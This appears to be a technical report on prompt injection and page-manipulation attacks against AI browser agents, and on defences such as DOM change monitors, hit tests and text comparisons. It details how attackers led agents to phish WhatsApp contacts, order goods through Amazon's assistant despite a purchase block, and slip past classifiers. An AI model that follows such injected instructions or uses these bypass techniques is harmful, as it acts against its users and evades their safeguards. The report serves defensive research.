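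Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers treat page content as untrusted, check the agent's actions against the user's request, ask before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and keep agents separate from ordinary browsing. Checking actions against the request looks especially useful here. Summarising a Reddit post doesn't require access to Gmail, so the check could stop the attack without finding the hidden text. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

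The report shows that the attack was possible, but it gives no success rate over repeated trials.

### From a newsletter to WhatsApp messages

Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, chose Atlas because it considered it the best protected AI browser it had tested. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes this sequence:

1. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X.
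2. A comment under the post, written by the attacker, sent the agent to the attacker's website.
3. The site looked like a genuine sign-up page. It presented several tasks as part of the sign-up and described them as taking place in a test copy of WhatsApp.
4. The agent opened the real WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and read the contact list.
5. It sent a phishing message to every contact.

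Zenity Labs describes no hidden text in the comment or on the website, so this was prompt injection but not hidden DOM injection. The instructions could have appeared in a screenshot.

Atlas had four relevant safeguards. One classifier screened for malicious pages, another screened for prompt injection, and a third checked whether the user wanted the agent to act on a sensitive site. The agent's instructions also required it to ask before sending a message. The researchers got past all four by changing how their site presented the tasks until each step seemed to be part of the user's request.

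They also noticed that the attack got further on a laptop than on a larger screen. From this and a later test with a long page, they concluded that Atlas checked the page one screen at a time as it scrolled down. No single part of the attacker's page looked bad enough to stop the agent.

If that is right, this check resembles a screenshot-based defence, and it failed even though the text was visible. If the text were hidden, the outcome would depend on whether Atlas's model also received text from the DOM, which the demonstration doesn't show.

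In another attack, a similar comment led Atlas to Amazon, where it filled a basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It then stopped at the final purchase button every time. According to Zenity Labs, a limit in Atlas's code prevents the agent from clicking that button, regardless of the model's output. But the limit didn't prevent the agent from asking Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus placed it.

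Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. Zenity Labs writes that there is no patch, because such a browser is designed to read pages and act on them.

That explanation is only partly convincing. No single change would stop every prompt injection, but OpenAI could fix some of the weaknesses in this demonstration, for instance by making the classifier check a long page as a whole. Zenity Labs recommends strict limits in code, and a limit on sending messages might have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

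### What a recording of the screen would show

The entries below are inferences from the two reports, assuming the user had recorded the screen during each attack, including the tabs where the agent worked.

| Attack | Text that misled the agent | Unrequested steps before the harm | Harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Covered by the spoiler tag | Opening the account page, the login page and Gmail | Reply on Reddit |
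| Atlas and WhatsApp | Visible | Opening WhatsApp and the contact list | Messages to contacts |
| Atlas and Amazon | Visible | Filling a basket and changing the address | Request to Rufus |

An investigator watching the Comet recording would see that something had gone wrong, because a request for a summary was followed by a visit to Gmail, but would need the page's text to find the cause. The Atlas recordings would probably show the cause as well, although the comment might appear on screen only briefly, among many others.

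In all three attacks, the agent did something unrelated to the request before it caused the main harm, so a user or monitoring program that knew the request could have stopped it in time. Atlas also displayed a warning. The coloured ribbon around its work turned red when it reached WhatsApp and stayed red while the agent sent the messages.

PUSV, Xu's screenshot comparison, would probably have allowed every step, because these attacks didn't need the screen to change while the model was planning a click. The agent clicked the targets it had chosen, but the attacker had influenced its plan.

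Some attacks would be even less visible in a screen recording. Fortune (2025) describes a user who demonstrated an attack on Atlas by giving buttons a hidden "copy to clipboard" action. A recording would show an ordinary click, because clipboard contents don't appear on screen until someone pastes them.

### Anthropic's test of hidden form fields

In 2025, Anthropic and 1,000 subscribers began testing an extension that lets Claude models operate Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the company tried attacks using malicious form fields in the DOM that people can't see, as well as instructions in web addresses and tab titles. A screenshot of the page alone would leave out the addresses and titles, but a recording of the whole screen might include them.

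The post reports results from two sets of attacks:

| Test set | Before the new safeguards | After them |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Four browser-specific attack types | 35.7% | 0% |

Anthropic ran the tests in a mode where Claude acted without asking for approval at most steps. The safeguards included new instructions to the model, blocks on high-risk website categories such as financial services, and early classifiers for suspicious instructions and requests for data.

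The result for browser-specific attacks is encouraging, but the post doesn't give the number of trials or a separate rate for hidden form fields. The smallest test that could produce the 35.7% rate is 14 trials with five successful attacks. If the second test also had only 14 trials, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 19%, at 95% confidence.

The post also doesn't define success for a hidden field. The agent might have typed personal data into it, as in EIA, or followed an instruction inside it. The two cases need different defences, because a field with an ordinary label may contain nothing that looks like an attack.

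### Stronger attacks and newer models

In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, out of those that the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the pilot | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
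| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The pilot's safeguards had halved the success rate in the earlier test, but they made little difference here. The improved classifiers scanned all untrusted content for commands, including those in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements.

The same thing happened in 2026, when Anthropic ran a new test with stronger attacks from professional security testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards from November failed against 16.7% of attacks, compared with 17.6% without safeguards. These figures aren't strictly comparable with November's 1.4%, because Anthropic also changed how it graded the attacks and let the model reason at length before acting. Even so, a low failure rate in one test doesn't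 guarantee a low rate against other attacks.

Newer models did much better. Without safeguards, the stronger attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.8% of cases. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and classified them all as low severity. It retired the test it had developed for the pilot because no attack in it succeeded against the newer models, even without the extra safeguards.

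The current safeguards have two main parts. Programs that Anthropic calls probes scan the content of a page or email when it reaches the model and warn the model about likely attacks. A classifier then compares each planned action with the user's original request and blocks any action that doesn't match.

The probes can examine text that a screenshot doesn't show. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the extension runs scripts inside each page to observe the DOM and extract its content for the model. The action classifier should also help against attacks like the one on Comet, where the agent took steps unrelated to the user's request.

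Neither part seems well suited to stopping an attack that puts a transparent layer over a button, because the layer has no text for a probe to detect and doesn't change the click that the agent plans. Anthropic's three posts about the extension report no test of that attack.

They also give no separate rate for hidden DOM attacks after the pilot. The published results for newer models are broader still:

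- **Opus 5 (July 2026).** The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the browser result in the system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, as 0% across 129 scenarios.
- **Opus 5.5 (September 2026).** The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card.
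- **Haiku 5.5 (October 2026).** Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports results for coding and computer use. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, most of the model's remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's models now resist prompt injection much better than they did in 2025. They don't show how much of the improvement applies to instructions or form fields that only the agent receives. If most of the attacks in a test are visible, the overall attack success rate could be near zero even if a rare type of hidden attack often worked.

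### What other companies publish

OpenAI has published more about how it protects Atlas than about how often those protections work. According to Fortune, the safeguards at Atlas's launch in October 2025 included a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites.

Logged out mode doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so it should work equally well against visible and hidden instructions. Both demonstrations would have failed against an agent without access to the user's Gmail or WhatsApp accounts. But such an agent can't answer the user's email, which is the kind of task these products advertise. Watch Mode depends on the user noticing something wrong on the screen, so it would help less with an invisible form field.

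*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses before criminals find them. OpenAI released a security update in December after a new class of attacks was discovered, according to Abdullahi (2025) in *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI also warned the problem may never be fully solved. Less than three weeks later, Zenity Labs sent OpenAI its two attacks.

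Google described its approach in a December 2025 post by Parker, *Architecting security for agentic capabilities in Chrome*. A 2026 paper on securing these browsers, *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites the post. Brave's timeline records two responses from Perplexity, an acknowledgement and an incomplete first fix.

VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for models available in spring 2026. Anthropic published prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered only tests of connectors, which link the model to other services, using known attacks. Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. Outsiders therefore can't use these documents to compare how well the three companies' browsers resist the same attack.

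Independent tests provide only a partial comparison. Zenity Labs found that a simple malicious page worked on Comet, while Atlas recognised the same approach and refused to continue. This suggests that Atlas was better protected against that page, but the result isn't a measured success rate. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Zenity's conference presentation, lists browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity as vulnerable but doesn't rank them.

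Gray Swan measured attack success rates, but for models rather than complete browsers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

These results also show why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

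1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks succeed quickly on some tasks but keep failing on others. An attacker who can post many comments or wait for many users needs only one of the weaker cases, so a low success rate for single attempts can understate the risk.

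## Watching the document for changes before each click

A program that records edits to the DOM can detect some changes that don't alter the screenshot, which PUSV's screenshot comparison misses. Jiang and colleagues built such a check, called pre-execution validation. It records changes to the page while the model plans, and cancels the action if it records any. On one agent, it cut the share of test cases in which the agent went wrong from 100% to 0%.

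Most of those cases involved visible changes, though, such as pop-ups and new prices. The check also can't flag a transparent layer or a hidden instruction that was already there when the agent captured the page. The researchers don't report how often the check cancels harmless actions.

### Three kinds of page change

The check targets TOCTOU flaws, in which the page changes after the agent captures it, so the same action then refers to a different element or value. Jiang and colleagues give an example without an attacker: on the Forbes home page, an advert loads late and covers part of the area the agent has chosen to click, so the click opens the advert.

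They sort page changes into three types:

- **Interface changes.** Elements appear, disappear or move, as when a pop-up covers a link.
- **Data changes.** The layout stays the same, but a price, stock level or balance changes.
- **Expiring state.** An action stops being valid after a certain time, as with a one-time login code.

The definition fits interface changes best. When a price changes, a click on "Buy" still reaches the same button, so the change is a flaw only if the price counts as part of what the action refers to. An expired code fits less well, because the agent enters the same code in the same field and only the server's response differs.

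### Ten agents on 14 test cases

The researchers built a benchmark called DynWeb, with nine pages that change on a fixed schedule. They added five cases on live websites.

| Type of change | Built pages | Live websites |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Pop-up over a link; rotating adverts; late advert that pushes a product down | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
| Data | Flight price; share price; stock level; auction bid | Share price on Yahoo Finance; Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap; shared Google Sheet |
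| Expiring state | One-time login code; timed CAPTCHA | None |

Each case has an instruction and a rule for judging the result. In the flight case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, but the price rises from $500 to $700 after the page opens. The page that follows the purchase button doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't notice the change after clicking.

All ten open-source agents failed some of the cases. The flaw appeared in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case in the table.

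| Agents | Interface changes | Data changes | Expiring state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use | 0 of 15 | 21 of 21 | 6 of 6 |
| The other seven | 35 of 35 | 49 of 49 | 14 of 14 |

The three agents in the first row click on named elements, so a pop-up over the chosen link doesn't change what their action refers to. If the link is gone, the action usually fails.

Naming the element doesn't help when the price changes. "Buy" is still the right button, but the agent's reason for clicking it has changed. Similarly, an agent can enter an expired login code in the correct field.

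The results are a yes or no for each combination, so they don't show how often each agent would fail. Some cases have little to do with security. On Yahoo Finance, the agent fails if it reports a share price that has since changed. When the price changes every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to answer will often be out of date, and a person might be too. Jiang and colleagues scored only whether the mismatch occurred, not what harm an attacker could do with it.

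### How pre-execution validation works

The check relies on two built-in browser tools. MutationObserver reports changes to the DOM, and ResizeObserver reports changes in element size.

1. When the agent captures the page, the monitor attaches a MutationObserver to the whole document, including any frames from the same site. It attaches a ResizeObserver to every visible element.
2. While the model plans, the first observer records added or removed elements, changes to text, and changes to selected attributes. The second records changes in size. The monitor starts watching new elements as they become visible and stops watching those that leave the visible area.
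3. Once the model has chosen an action, the monitor reads the records immediately before the agent carries it out.
4. If there are no records, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor cancels it and alerts the user that the page has changed.

If *M* is the set of DOM records and *R* the set of size records, the agent may act only when

*M* ∪ *R* = ∅.

Jiang and colleagues write that the monitor looks for changes that could affect the pending action, but the monitor's rule doesn't take the action into account. A new paragraph at the bottom of the page would therefore cancel a click at the top.

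Just before a click, the monitor can collect pending DOM records, but it can't do the same for size changes. The browser normally delivers DOM records in batches, and MDN's *MutationObserver* describes a method that collects any undelivered records at once and empties the queue. W3C's *Resize Observer Module Level 1*, a draft standard, has no such method. According to W3C's explanation of the design, the browser delivers size reports once per frame, after layout. At 60 frames per second, the monitor could therefore miss size changes from about the last 17 milliseconds.

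The published rule also needs an exception for a ResizeObserver's first report on each element, which arrives even if nothing has changed. The observer compares each element's size with the last size it reported, and the draft sets the initial value to −1 by −1. No element has a negative size, so the first comparison always produces a report. In a 2024 bug report, joliss found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari send this first report even for an element that isn't attached to the page.

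If the monitor applied the rule literally, these first reports would cancel almost every action. The working version probably discards them, since it let some actions through in a later timing test.

### Results on one agent

Jiang and colleagues added the check to a sample agent published by OpenAI, which had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent went wrong in any run.

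| Set-up | Cases with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Warning about page updates in the agent's instructions | 100% |
| Pre-execution validation | 0% |

The warning made no difference because the agent still chose its action from an old view of the page. With pre-execution validation, none of the 140 runs failed. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 2%.

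A rate of 0% means only that the agent never took the wrong action. The researchers don't report how often it finished the task. In the expired-code case, cancelling the action still leaves the user logged out. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from finishing could exploit the check by changing the page repeatedly.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for a typical model response. It can't fully close the gap between observation and action, because the page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the final check and the action. If planning takes ten seconds, an attacker has about 77 times less time to act undetected than before.

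An appendix estimates the attacker's chance of hitting this short window. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the window lasts *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than *b* − *a*, an attacker who changes the page at one chosen moment succeeds with a probability of at most

*w* / (*b* − *a*).

For planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, this gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The measured rates were about a tenth of that. A change at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. Jiang and colleagues note that real planning times and windows don't match the model exactly.

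In both sets of trials, the attacker had to guess when the agent would act. The researchers argue that a site can't observe how long planning takes. But a page can sometimes detect an agent's input just before a click, such as pointer movement. The trials didn't test an attacker who reacted to such signals.

### What the observers can miss

The monitor watches only selected attributes to avoid reacting to cosmetic changes. The published list includes an element's identifier and class, the addresses of links and images, settings that disable or hide an element, and descriptions for screen readers. According to MDN, a MutationObserver reports only changes that match its options. The monitor therefore doesn't record a change to any other attribute, whatever its effect.

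The list omits some attributes that can determine whether an element takes clicks or where a form sends its data. It may be incomplete, since Jiang and colleagues introduce it with "including".

The transparent layer in Xu's experiment was in the document from the start, and a script later switched it on without adding an element. Whether the MutationObserver would record the switch depends on how the script made the change and whether the monitor's list covers that change.

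Jiang and colleagues argue that the ResizeObserver helps detect changes before a click. In their example, an overlay high in the stacking order leaves the DOM tree unchanged but alters the rectangles of the elements underneath, so they conclude that the observer would readily detect it.

Both parts of the example are doubtful. Adding an overlay changes the tree, so the MutationObserver should record it. Placing one element over another doesn't normally resize the one underneath, and the draft standard requires a report only when an element's size differs from the last reported size. A discussion in W3C's *Add offset position to rects* confirms that changes in position alone don't count, and WebKit's *ResizeObserver tests* check that moving an element produces no report. In Xu's experiment, the page looked identical before and after, which implies that the button kept its size and place.

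The observer could detect the layer itself, because the layer had a size of zero until the browser drew it and then grew to cover the page. But the monitor initially watches only visible elements, and the layer wasn't visible at first. Detection would depend on how the monitor finds elements that become visible later, whether a transparent element counts as visible, and what happens to the layer's first size report. Jiang and colleagues don't explain these details.

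Scripts can also change what happens after a click without editing the DOM, and neither observer detects such a change. The table compares the monitor with a second screenshot. Most of its entries are inferences from the design and the browser specifications.

| What the attacker does | Second screenshot differs | Monitor records a change |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a pop-up during planning | Yes | Yes |
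| Changes a price during planning | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a transparent layer during planning | No | Yes |
| Switches on an existing layer during planning | No | Depends on the method |
| Changes a form's destination during planning | No | Only if the list covers it |
| Adds a transparent layer or hidden text before the capture | No | No |

The monitor has a clear advantage when an attacker adds a transparent layer during planning, although neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xu tested it against this attack. It may also be better at detecting price changes, because altering a few digits could change only a few hundred pixels, too few to trigger PUSV's comparison of the screen outside the square around the click.

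The last row describes the most serious limitation, which applies to the fake form fields in the EIA experiments. Those fields were on the page before the agent chose where to type. The monitor might record that a field was removed later, but the data would already have been stolen.

A detected layer could still succeed on the second attempt, because the monitor clears its records after an alert. If the agent then captures the page again with the layer still there, the layer becomes part of the new baseline and the next click can go ahead. The alert would help only if someone investigated the document and not just the screen.

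The monitor also has to be protected from the page's scripts, which the attacker controls in this scenario. It could run in a separate environment from the page, as browser extensions can. However, Xu points out that a document monitor has no information about other programs' windows, so it wouldn't detect the two attacks that put a visible window over the browser.

### False alarms on busy pages

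Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshed adverts, can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts. They give no false alarm rate in the main results or the appendices. All 14 test cases involve pages that change, so they can't show how often the agent would work normally on a stable page.

A simple model gives an idea of the problem. If harmless changes happen at random, at an average of λ per second, the chance that none occurs during a planning time of Δ seconds is

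e<sup>−λΔ</sup>.

With one change every 30 seconds and a planning time of ten seconds, the monitor would cancel about 28% of actions. The chance of completing 20 actions without a cancellation would be about 0.1%. With one change every five seconds, the monitor would cancel about 86% of actions.

Those rates are plausible for some sites. Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, both among the live test cases, update their prices every few seconds, so an agent there might rarely get permission to act.

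The attribute list reduces false alarms only partly, because many sites change an element's class to animate it, and clocks and visitor counters change text. Adverts in frames from other sites should cause fewer alarms because the MutationObserver doesn't monitor changes inside those frames, but it therefore also misses malicious changes there.

The researchers suggest that websites avoid unnecessary layout changes and keep adverts away from important controls. This would help agents and people on well-run sites, but a site that earns money from adverts may have little reason to do it.

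### Two proposed browser features

To close the remaining 0.13-second window, Jiang and colleagues propose two features that browsers could offer to agents. Neither exists as a general browser feature today.

The first is a brief freeze of part of the page. The browser would stop scripts from changing elements or layout in that part, or from placing anything over it, while the rest of the page kept working. An agent could freeze the area around "Place Order", check it, click, then release it. The researchers suggest the frozen part could be a branch of the DOM, a frame, or the area where hit testing selects the target. Freezing only the button's branch might not be enough, because an element elsewhere in the document can still cover the button.

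Freezing the page would preserve any transparent layer that was already active, so the agent would still need to check which element would receive the click. The freeze also wouldn't affect the server, so a fare could rise to $700 while the page still showed $500, and a login code would expire as usual.

The second feature is an action with a precondition. The agent would send the browser an action and a condition on its target, such as the target's identity, rectangle, or a hash of its attributes. The browser would check the condition and perform the action in a single step. If the condition no longer held, the browser would return an error, and the agent would capture the page and plan again.

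Let *f*(*s*) be the chosen properties of the page in state *s*. The browser would act only if

*f*(*s*<sub>u</sub>) = *f*(*s*<sub>c</sub>),

where *s*<sub>c</sub> is the state at the check and *s*<sub>u</sub> the state at the use.

This should cause fewer false alarms than the monitor's rule, because an advert elsewhere on the page wouldn't affect *f*. But its protection depends on which properties the agent includes. A transparent layer over the button doesn't change the button's rectangle, so a condition based only on the rectangle would still hold. A condition requiring the button to receive the click would fail, as it should. The condition would also have to include the form to detect a changed form destination, and the price if the purchase has a price limit.

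An agent that works only from screenshots couldn't set such a condition by itself, because screenshots don't identify the element at the click point. The browser could look up that element when the agent captures the page. But if a transparent layer were already active, the lookup would return the layer, and the condition would still hold when the click arrived.

Agents can already make similar checks without new browser features, but the check and the action remain separate steps. Michelson, Bibal and Minton describe LEASH, a framework that divides a task into small units and has the agent examine the page before and after each action. Jiang and colleagues also suggest asking a language model to judge whether the result of an action matches the agent's intention. They warn that this adds a model call to every step and that the judgement may be wrong.

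A more fundamental change would be to stop relying on clicks. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that clicks and keystrokes are brittle and hard to verify, and propose typed actions called Web Verbs instead. A shop might offer an "order" action that takes a product, a maximum price and a delivery address. A transparent layer couldn't intercept the order because there would be no click, but the agent would still have to trust the shop to carry it out correctly.

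## Combining checks of the screen, the operating system and the document

Screenshot checks and document checks miss different attacks, so using both could make an agent safer. Xu proposes adding a fingerprint of the DOM to PUSV, the screenshot comparison, but didn't build one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a document check and a screenshot check against fake cookie notices. They report that the two checks together caught 5 of 10 attacks and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks.

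Another approach is to limit what an agent can do after it has read something malicious. SPIDES, the system by Zverev and colleagues, stopped every attack in its own benchmark this way, but it can't protect users if an attacker alters the DOM of a site they trust.

### Attacks that reach the model through the picture

An agent that receives only screenshots can't read hidden text, but an attacker can still influence it through the pixels. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, changed a page's colours by amounts too small for people to notice, so that the model chose the attacker's action. The attack has three steps:

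1. The attacker chooses an action, such as a click at a certain point, and collects requests that users might plausibly make on that page.
2. An optimisation program searches for small colour changes that make the model likely to choose the action.
3. Code in the page applies those changes when the browser draws it.

Let *x* be the page's normal pixel values, δ the changes, *p* a user's request and *a*\* the attacker's chosen action. In simplified form, the program minimises

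Σ<sub>*p*</sub> −log Pr(*a*\* | *p*, *M*(*x* + δ)), with |δ<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

The limit ε keeps the changes imperceptible. *M* converts the browser's pixel values into the screenshot, and it depends on the monitor's colour profile. The optimisation can't work through this conversion directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it for each type of monitor.

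The attack's success rate with Gemma-3 was 91 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's, so it must have been at least 91%. However, the attacker needs the model's internal parameters, which are public for open models such as Gemma but not for most commercial ones.

Unlike a transparent layer, WebInject changes the pixels, so a good enough detector could find the changes in a screenshot. PUSV probably wouldn't, because the changes are there from the start. A document check might detect the code that applies them.

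Visible pop-ups are a simpler way to mislead the same kind of agent. Zhang and colleagues tested pop-ups whose button led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in form or a page asking for permissions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs on an agent that received only screenshots.

The rate was 89.3% for an agent that also received a list of the page's elements. The list gave each element's role and label but left out link addresses, which are the most useful evidence. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, and larger commercial models may be more resistant.

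### Words that only the screen shows

An agent that reads only the document has the opposite problem, because the browser may draw words that the document doesn't contain. Paz describes a test page by the security company LayerX that does this with a custom font.

A font file determines which shape the browser draws for each character. The font on the test page works as a substitution cipher, so the browser displays a passage of meaningless characters as readable instructions, and ordinary English as nonsense. The page also shrinks the ordinary English to one pixel and gives it the background colour.

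The page's document contains fan fiction about a video game and a short passage that looks like encoded data, but a person looking at the screen sees instructions that, if followed, would give an attacker remote control of their computer. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) links the technique to ClickFix attacks, in which criminals trick people into infecting their own computers.

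In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and all of them said it was. Microsoft fully addressed the problem. Google accepted the report but later closed it. Most other companies rejected the report, usually as outside the scope of AI model security.

The assistants in this test read the page's HTML without rendering it or clicking on anything. The target was a person who relied on the assistant's advice, so the test doesn't show that the same page would mislead a browsing agent. An agent with a screenshot would at least receive the instructions that the person sees.

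### Detectors that receive both

A detector that receives both the screenshot and the HTML may still not use them well. WARD, one of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, is a small model designed to judge a page from these two inputs and the user's task. It made almost no difference, although the HTML contained the malicious address.

The table gives results for the agent with a screenshot and an element list. Except in the last row, the false alarms come from 60 runs on clean pages and pages with ordinary cookie banners.

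| Defence | What it examines | Attack success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89.3% | None |
| WARD, larger version | Task, screenshot and HTML | 87.0% | 0 of 60 |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 15.9% | 0 of 60 |
| DeAction | Task, screenshot and proposed action | 70.4% | 43 of 60 |
| WARD, retrained on the attack pages | Task, screenshot and HTML | 0% | 76.7% of harmless pop-ups |

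SnapGuard's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all its alarms came from a test of the page's visual complexity, and plain borders in this agent's screenshots pushed most attack pages below that test's threshold. Overall, the defences did worse when the attacker could revise the pop-ups in response to each defence.

The retrained version of WARD stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The harmless pop-ups had the same design as the attack pop-ups but no malicious destination, so the detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups rather than check where their buttons led.

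A fixed rule could use the HTML more directly by looking up a button's destination before the click and asking the user about downloads or unfamiliar sites. But it would interrupt some normal tasks, because shops often send customers to a separate site to pay or sign in. The benchmark used placeholder addresses on local servers, so it doesn't show how well WARD would recognise a real phishing address.

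### What a document fingerprint would contain

Xu calls the missing part of PUSV "L2c (DOM fingerprinting)" but doesn't specify how it would work. A fingerprint is usually a hash, a short value calculated from data so that different data almost always gives a different value. PUSV could hash the DOM when the agent takes its screenshot and again just before the click, then cancel the click if the hashes differed.

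A hash of the whole document would be simple but impractical. A clock or visitor counter would change it, and the hash wouldn't show what had changed. A more useful fingerprint would cover only what determines the effect of the click. For "Place Order", that would include:

- **The element that would receive the click.** This would reveal a transparent layer that a script had switched on after the screenshot.
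- **The destination.** The fingerprint needs the form's address and any different address set on the button itself.
- **The data in the form.** This includes the delivery address, the price and any fields that don't appear on the screen.
- **The source of the surrounding frame.** A button from the shop and an identical button from an advertiser shouldn't have the same fingerprint.
- **The scripts that respond to the click.** These can redirect an order even if the form itself stays the same.

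Scripts are the hardest part to check. A script can attach code to a button, to run when the button is clicked, without leaving any trace in the HTML. A browser's debugging tools can list this code, but the code may fetch further instructions from a server, so two identical lists don't guarantee that a click will do the same thing each time.

Agents that click at coordinates also pose a practical problem, because the model hasn't yet chosen a point when the agent takes its screenshot. The checker could run a hit test on a grid of points and store the results. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a grid with 10-pixel spacing has about 20,700 points. Testing only the centre of each button and link would take less computation, but the agent may click elsewhere.

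The checker must also convert the screen coordinates into positions on the page, accounting for the browser window's position and the zoom level, or it will test the wrong point.

Like Jiang and colleagues' monitor, even a complete fingerprint would miss a transparent layer or hidden text already there when the agent captured the page.

### Checks that don't need an earlier version

To find something that was there from the start, a checker can compare different kinds of evidence about the page at the same moment.

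For a click, the checker can start with a hit test at the chosen point. If the intended target is "Place Order" but the hit test returns an unnamed layer, the checker should cancel the click. Playwright already performs a similar check when an agent clicks on a named element. But an attacker could give the layer the same hidden name as the button, so the checker must also test whether a person can see the element.

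Intersection Observer v2, the browser feature that lets advertisers check that nothing covers their content, could help here. Using it to test the real button wouldn't reveal a fully transparent layer, so the checker should find the element that would receive the click and test whether that element is visible, which a fully transparent layer would not be.

A layer that is invisible only because it has no background colour or content might pass, since the feature doesn't test whether an element has anything to show. The checker would need another rule, such as rejecting a click on an element if neither it nor anything inside it has text, an image, a border or a background.

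The same method could protect typing. Before the agent enters a name, the checker could confirm that a person can see the chosen field. This should stop the agent from typing into the fully transparent fields used in the EIA experiments, however many other hidden elements the page contained. Playwright's visibility test isn't enough because it counts transparent elements as visible.

Hidden instructions need a check when the agent reads the page, before it has chosen an action. Let *D* be the words that the agent receives from the document, and *V* the words that a text-recognition program finds in a screenshot of the full page. The two differences are

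*D* \ *V*, the words in the document but not on the screen, and

*V* \ *D*, the words on the screen but not in the document.

An off-screen instruction would be in *D* \ *V*, the text that is in the document but not on the screen. On LayerX's test page, the fan fiction would be in *D* \ *V* and the dangerous instructions would be in *V* \ *D*, the text that is on the screen but not in the document, so the checker should look at both differences. Paz notes that most assistants can't compare a page's text with its rendered form by default.

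Text recognition makes mistakes, however. If it misreads 2% of the words on a 1,000-word page, 20 words will appear to be missing from the screen, and a short malicious instruction could be that long. Looking for several missing words in a row would help, because recognition errors are usually more scattered.

### Which checks detect which attacks

The table combines Xu's measurements with inferences from how the other checks would work. It assumes that the visible windows belong to another program and appear after the screenshot. The text comparison runs when the agent reads the page, and the hit test includes the visibility check described above.

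| Check | Visible overlay | Window swap | Transparent overlay | Hidden text from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture around the click | Only full-screen windows, in 30 of 45 trials (measured) | Yes (measured) | No (measured) | No (inferred) |
| Rest of the screen | Yes (measured) | No, according to Xu (measured, but doubtful) | No, apart from one false alarm (measured) | No (inferred) |
| New window titles | Dialog only; full-screen result not given (measured) | No (measured) | No (measured) | No (inferred) |
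| Topmost window at the click point | Yes, if it covers the point (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Document fingerprint | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, if it became active after the screenshot (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Hit test in the browser | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Document text against visible text | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, with false alarms (inferred) |

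The result for the window swap in the second row is doubtful because it conflicts with the window's reported size and position.

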